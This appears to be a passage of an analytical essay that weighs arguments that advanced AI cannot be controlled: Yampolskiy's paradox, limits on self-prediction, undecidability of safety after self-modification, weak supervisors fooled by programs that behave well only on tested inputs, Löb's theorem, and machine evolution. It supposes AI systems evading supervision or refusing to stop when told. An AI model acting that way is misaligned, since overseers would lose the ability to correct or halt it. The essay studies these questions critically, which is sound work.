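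Vinding's argument is strong on permanence, because no future brain scanner could find a preference that doesn't exist. It is weaker on the slack test, as his own conclusion reflects. He rules out a machine that does exactly what people would want, but thinks people can still sensibly give machines rough rules based on a compromise between their values. A person whose preferences leave most future dilemmas open may still be quite certain that no machine should demolish Phoenix with its residents inside, and a rule against that doesn't require a complete account of what anybody wants.

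## The argument that control must eventually fail

A rule against demolishing cities protects people only if they can make an AI system follow it. To do that, they need to be able to direct, correct or stop the system, both now and after it changes. Four arguments conclude that people cannot keep this kind of control over a sufficiently advanced system. The first starts from contradictory orders, the second from the limits of self-prediction, the third from self-modification and the fourth from evolution.

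### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that researchers work on controlling AI without having shown that the problem has a solution. He concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to stop.

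| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | It stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | It stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | It infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and stops at the next rest area |
| Delegated | It does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

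He argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox. Suppose someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so no AI can obey every order.

No AI can consistently obey the order "disobey", but neither can a soldier or a waiter, and nobody concludes that armies and restaurants are uncontrollable. The problem is that the order contradicts itself. A toy car whose remote control has buttons only for left, right, forward and stop can obey every order it receives, because it can't be told to disobey. A more capable system could point out the contradiction and wait for another order. Its owner would lose nothing, since no action would have counted as obeying. Operators need certain orders, such as "stop", to work every time, and the paradox doesn't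 affect those.

Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is more serious. Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people might want things very different from what we want, and might even decide that humans should stop having children. The AI would then be serving them instead of us. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, and concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both."

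Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If a passenger orders the car to drive off a bridge, the car must either overrule the passenger or let them die. But most people would call a car safe and under control if it refused that order and obeyed thousands of others. Yampolskiy aims to show that a system cannot have both properties with 100 per cent certainty. He accepts that a system with a suitable balance between them could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk. He considers partial safety insufficient where human extinction is possible. That is a reasonable judgement about how much risk to accept, but the paradox does not support it. He also says, without deriving it, that people's control falls as an AI's capability rises.

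He also argues that if malicious users cannot control an AI, neither can the rest of us, and if they can, the AI is unsafe. This overlooks the possibility of giving control to some people and not others, as a bank does with its vault. Another writer he quotes makes the better point that someone could strip the safeguards out of a safe AI and distribute the altered program so widely that nobody could recall it. That is a serious problem for security and law, but the original system would still be under control.

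He also appeals to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby observed that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would have nothing to respond to. A thermostat works this way, yet it can keep a room within a degree of the right temperature. The result therefore fails the slack test in any task where small errors are tolerable and there is time to correct them.

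### Whether an AI can predict its own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them, because people can't know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will tend to do. They reject the objection that knowing its goals is enough, as when a spectator expects AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to win without being able to predict its next move. They argue that nobody can find out what goals a trained system has without already being able to predict its behaviour. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors. If it prefers red floors, it might start painting the ground once it has red paint.

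They then argue that certain prediction is impossible:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out.
2. A method for predicting whether an AI is safe would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to itself.
3. The AI would then know the result of its deliberation about harmful actions in advance, which contradicts the first premise.

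An AI that learned of a prediction might also deliberately do the opposite, as the program Contrary does with its checker's predictions, but the argument requires only that deliberation has no shortcut. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this as intuitively plausible and do not claim to have proved it. They accept that an outsider with detailed enough knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. The calculation would take far more work than the choice, so it would be no use to the person choosing.

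Even if deliberation has no short cut, the conclusion does not follow, because it can be possible to predict that a decision will be safe without predicting the decision itself. For example, it can be certain that a chess program's next move will be legal before the program has done any of the work of choosing it. Kuhn's shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, says that alignment requires people to predict only "some aspects" of a system's behaviour. This weaker requirement is more plausible, but also easier to meet.

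A defender could answer that the rules of chess hold whatever the program decides, but many harms depend on what an AI decides. An assistant that can write any email can also write a fraudulent one, so predicting that it won't requires knowing something about how it chooses. Certainty about this may well be unattainable, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not apply to predictions that are only highly probable. People make such predictions about themselves all the time, as when someone is fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

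They would accept probable predictions only with a provable margin of error, which they doubt anyone can supply for a general AI. One of their reasons is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 and summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They infer that a controller would have to be about as complex as the AI, and so just as hard to trust. But the theorem shows only that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds the same way to the same state of the system. Many states can share a response, so a regulator can be much simpler than the system it regulates. A thermostat, for example, has only two responses, on and off, for a room whose air molecules can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways.

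Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a predictor that is more complex than the AI, but they worry that it would be intelligent too and would need a predictor of its own. For a single known input, a tester can avoid this problem by running an isolated copy of the AI with the same settings and seeing what it does. This takes as much computation as running the original, and it doesn't work for an agent whose next input depends on how the world responds to its last action.

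One reader of *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* commented that the lack of guarantees was already well known and that most alignment researchers had given up on them. Kuhn replied that people should become more pessimistic about alignment once they realise that it requires prediction. This is right for anyone who had hoped to learn an AI's goals without evidence about its behaviour, but it gives other people no new reason for pessimism.

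### Whether safety survives the next change

A safe AI might become unsafe by rewriting itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that turns each program into its next version. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe), provided that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets two technical conditions. The effect of Φ must depend only on what the program computes, and a program that never answers anything must count as unsafe and remain unsafe. Keeping the same safety status is then a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

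His own example contradicts his further conclusion that, even when people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and deletes all its other answers. Every new version is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can tell that Φ will make it unsafe. The only undecidable question here is whether the present version is safe.

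Other rules do make it undecidable whether the new version is safe, even when people know the old version is safe. Suppose the new version always first searches the old version's answers for a 1, and replies only after finding one. Let the old version answer 1 to the number *n* if some computation *T* has stopped within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. The old version answers every input, but the new one answers only if *T* eventually stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether the new version was safe would therefore solve the halting problem. So the conclusion is true of some kinds of self-modification, but not of every kind that meets his conditions.

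Gumbau Mezquita also argues that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. But an assistant might learn new facts every day while all its payments go through a fixed program that refuses large amounts, and the limit on payments would still hold. He allows for something like this, saying that his theorem may not apply if the system can make only a small set of permitted changes, though he says the system would then lose some of its capacity to improve.

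Developers could instead require a proof with every change. They would start with a version they had proved safe, and the system would install a new version only with a proof that the new version was safe and would impose the same requirement on its successor. Every later version would then be safe too. Like any conservative checker, the system would have to reject some harmless improvements for lack of a proof.

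Gumbau Mezquita objects that a chain of certificates never certifies lasting safety. That is true if each certificate covers only the current version, but here each one also covers the rule for choosing the next version. He also points out that checking takes time, so a system that runs its new version before the check is complete will act without a certificate until then. Making the system wait would fix this, though a company racing its competitors might not want the delay.

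### Who supervises the supervisor

Another approach is to have one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI it checks will miss some of that AI's behaviour, which could include harmful behaviour. A supervisor strong enough to miss nothing would, he argues, also be a general, self-modifying AI and need a supervisor of its own. However many levels there are, nobody has certified the top one. He applies this argument to proposals in which AI systems debate each other in front of a judge or help people evaluate stronger systems.

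His weak supervisor can only test a limited set of inputs. To defeat it, he constructs a series of programs in which version *t* behaves well on inputs 0 to *t*, the ones tested so far, and badly on all the rest. A supervisor that read the program's text could find the instruction to misbehave on any input above *t*. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the system it checks if that system has to supply proofs. The programs that checked the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have discovered it. A proof checker also never needs to modify itself, whereas the theorem about supervisors assumes that all of them do.

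People would still have to trust the checker's design and the specification it uses. Nobody can yet write such proofs about the values of a large neural network, so its supervisors have to rely on its behaviour and internal activity, and there is a real danger that they will miss something.

### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

A system that demands proofs of safety runs into difficulty when its successor will act on proofs too. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system *S* that includes ordinary arithmetic. It wants to build a more capable successor that will open a valve only after finding a proof in *S* that opening it is safe. Before approving the successor, the AI would like to prove this:

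If *S* proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *S* can prove "if *S* proves *P*, then *P*" only if *S* also proves *P* itself. The AI can therefore establish that the successor's proof about the valve would be reliable only if *S* already proves that opening the valve is safe. The same is true of every other decision the successor might face, so the AI cannot give the successor general approval in advance, even though the AI would act on the same proofs if it found them itself.

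Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *S* proves "if *S* proves *P*, then *P*", and we add "*P* is false" to *S* as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that *S* does not prove *P*. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "*P* is false" to *S* produces a contradiction exactly when *S* proves *P*. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so *S* proves *P*.

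In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and examined partial ways around it. One is to give the successor a weaker formal system. An AI that reasons in *S* together with an axiom that *S*'s proofs are reliable can approve a successor that uses *S* alone. Each successor then has fewer such axioms than its predecessor, so a finite supply eventually runs out. Another is for the original AI to stay in place and check each proof the successor finds. This works because both accept proofs in *S*, but the successor can never act alone.

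A third approach, logical induction, gives up certainty. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published the method in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time, and in the long run it comes to trust its own later probabilities. It is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasoner can have a form of self-trust without contradiction.

Löb's theorem limits what *S* can prove about its own proofs, but it does not make any of those proofs wrong. Mathematicians routinely rely on axioms that cannot prove their own consistency. Similarly, engineers who trust *S* can reason from outside *S* that a whole line of successors using it will be safe, or they can build in a fixed proof checker that no version is allowed to alter. They could still be mistaken about *S* or the facts they feed into it.

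### Safe, trusted and general

A recent theorem also relies on the gap between what a system can prove and what people who trust it can prove. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under strict definitions of all three. An AI is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving any problem that a human can provably solve.

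In the simplest case, the AI always answers, and it always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan use a version of Contrary with the AI as its checker. If the AI answers that the program always finishes, the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI cannot answer that the program finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this in a few lines. The AI itself cannot say that the program finishes, however good its reasons, so by their definition it is not an AGI.

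The definition of AGI is extremely demanding, since failing a single riddle disqualifies a system. People face similar riddles, such as the sentence "Smith will never assert this sentence." If Smith never says anything false, he can never assert it, because doing so would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, and anyone else who trusts Smith can say so, but nobody would think Smith less intelligent because he can't. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they note that the AI might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A second AI could solve the first one's riddle, but there would be another riddle that the second AI could not solve.

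The theorem holds up better under a weaker definition of safety. In one version, the AI gives probabilities that may be off by up to 25 percentage points, but it still always abstains on some program that provably stops at least 99 per cent of the time. A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. For any number of steps *T*, some program has a short proof that it will not stop within *T* steps, but the AI must answer "don't know" about that program unless the AI itself runs for almost *T* steps.

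In this theorem, safety means only that an AI makes no false claims. An AI that sometimes made false claims could still stop when told to, so the theorem doesn't show that people will lose control of an AGI. An AI could also do great damage without ever saying anything false.

### Machines that evolve away from their makers

The arguments so far concern logic and computation. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make one about physical machinery, which they call substrate-needs convergence. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life. Will Petillo set out the reasoning in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with Ellen's help. In condensed form, it runs as follows:

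1. No system can observe, model and control everything that affects it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself therefore has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects make parts of the machinery grow or spread more than anyone intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts.
5. Holding back this selection requires more control than any system can have.
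6. Goals that do not serve the growth of the machinery gradually disappear.
7. Machines need conditions that kill people, and they have a competitive advantage over living things.
8. The machines therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values they started with.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen uses temperature as an example. Making silicon chips requires heat above 1,400 °C, and computation runs best in extreme cold, while people need to stay close to room temperature throughout their lives. Ellen expects machine evolution to be fast, because factories can produce hardware in days or months and code can be copied exactly. Landry estimates that this evolution would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

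Apart from the first two steps and the fifth, most of this argument is empirical. It depends on how often harmful variants arise, how strongly selection favours them and whether machines would outcompete living things. Nobody has measured any of these, because the machinery does not exist yet. The conflict over living conditions also depends on scale, and becomes fatal only if the machinery expands without limit. Chip factories already contain lethal heat and poisonous chemicals, but people can live nearby because walls separate them from these hazards.

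Readers who discussed Petillo's summary agreed that the fifth step is the crux. Petillo claims only that the argument as a whole is plausible, and does not try to prove this step. He illustrates it with two physical systems. The random motions of gas molecules average out, so the pressure of a gas is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors can grow until a forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, even a superintelligence could not foresee the effects of its actions.

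When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that it uses an unfamiliar form of reasoning and that people first need to spend a lot of time understanding the premises. That may be so, but a proof that readers cannot inspect fails the derivation test. The fifth step also lacks the kind of experimental support that exists for the laws that rule out perpetual motion.

He believes it because selection acts on all the physical effects of a machine's parts, whereas control acts only on effects that the system can detect, model and correct. This is true, but it doesn't determine whether selection will overcome control. A gardener can't track every seed that lands on a lawn, but regular mowing keeps it free of trees. Mowing also favours weeds that grow below the blades, and Ellen similarly argues that methods that remove every harmful variant they detect leave the ones they can't detect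 to spread.

Several critics think a superintelligence could cope. One commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* pointed out that copies of an AI could keep checking one another and shut down any that had become corrupted. If each copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of an error, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong only about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Ellen answered that this works for flipped bits but not for subtler faults, such as the combined effects of many automated factories. He is right that voting works only if the copies do not share the same fault. Adding more copies would not reveal a harmful side effect that all of them had overlooked.

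The same commenter suggested that an aligned AI could keep most of its machinery on other planets, or foresee the danger and shut itself down, and noted that one workable escape would disprove the claim of impossibility. Ellen replied that these suggestions work only if the AI stays aligned long enough to carry them out, which is the point in dispute. But neither side can assume the answer, and the burden of proof is on whoever claims that every escape must fail.

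One reader of Petillo's summary objected that everything possible happens eventually given infinite time, so what matters is whether the process would be fast enough to be relevant. Another doubted that small errors must add up to a disaster, since fallible people already run some systems with very low failure rates. A critic quoted in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* expected control to be easier for a superintelligence, because building and maintaining protections takes intelligence. Petillo thinks more intelligence also requires more components, which produces more unforeseen interactions. Which effect would be larger is another empirical question.

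Self-sustaining machines may still be unsafe. Values that hold for a decade might not survive centuries of copying and competition, and a developer who plans to release such machines should be able to address that risk. The argument supports a warning about a possible long-term danger, but not the claim that no design could avoid it.

### An idle program and a very fast saint

People who reject impossibility claims sometimes give an example of a safe AI. The simplest is a program that stops as soon as it starts, which is harmless and predictable. It refutes the claim that no safe AI can exist, but not the arguments about self-prediction, self-modification and evolution, because it doesn't deliberate, rewrite itself or run factories. A chess program is a better example because it is useful and people can switch it off, even though it plays far better than they do. But Yampolskiy accepts that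 people can control at least some narrow systems, so the chess program doesn't refute his argument either.

A more ambitious example is a computer simulation of exceptionally wise and kind people that runs 10,000 times faster than a human brain. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky made the related point that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice. If an accurate simulation of a kind person would also be kind, a machine could be both good and far more capable than any of us.

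Nobody knows how to build such a simulation, and decent behaviour in ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone would behave with so much power. The simulated people would live through about 27 years for each day outside, so their values could change a great deal within a week. They would also depend on artificial hardware, which Landry and Ellen's argument covers. They would have their own plans, and even if they stayed kind, they might refuse to stop when told to. The example is therefore much better evidence that a machine could be aligned than that it could be controlled.
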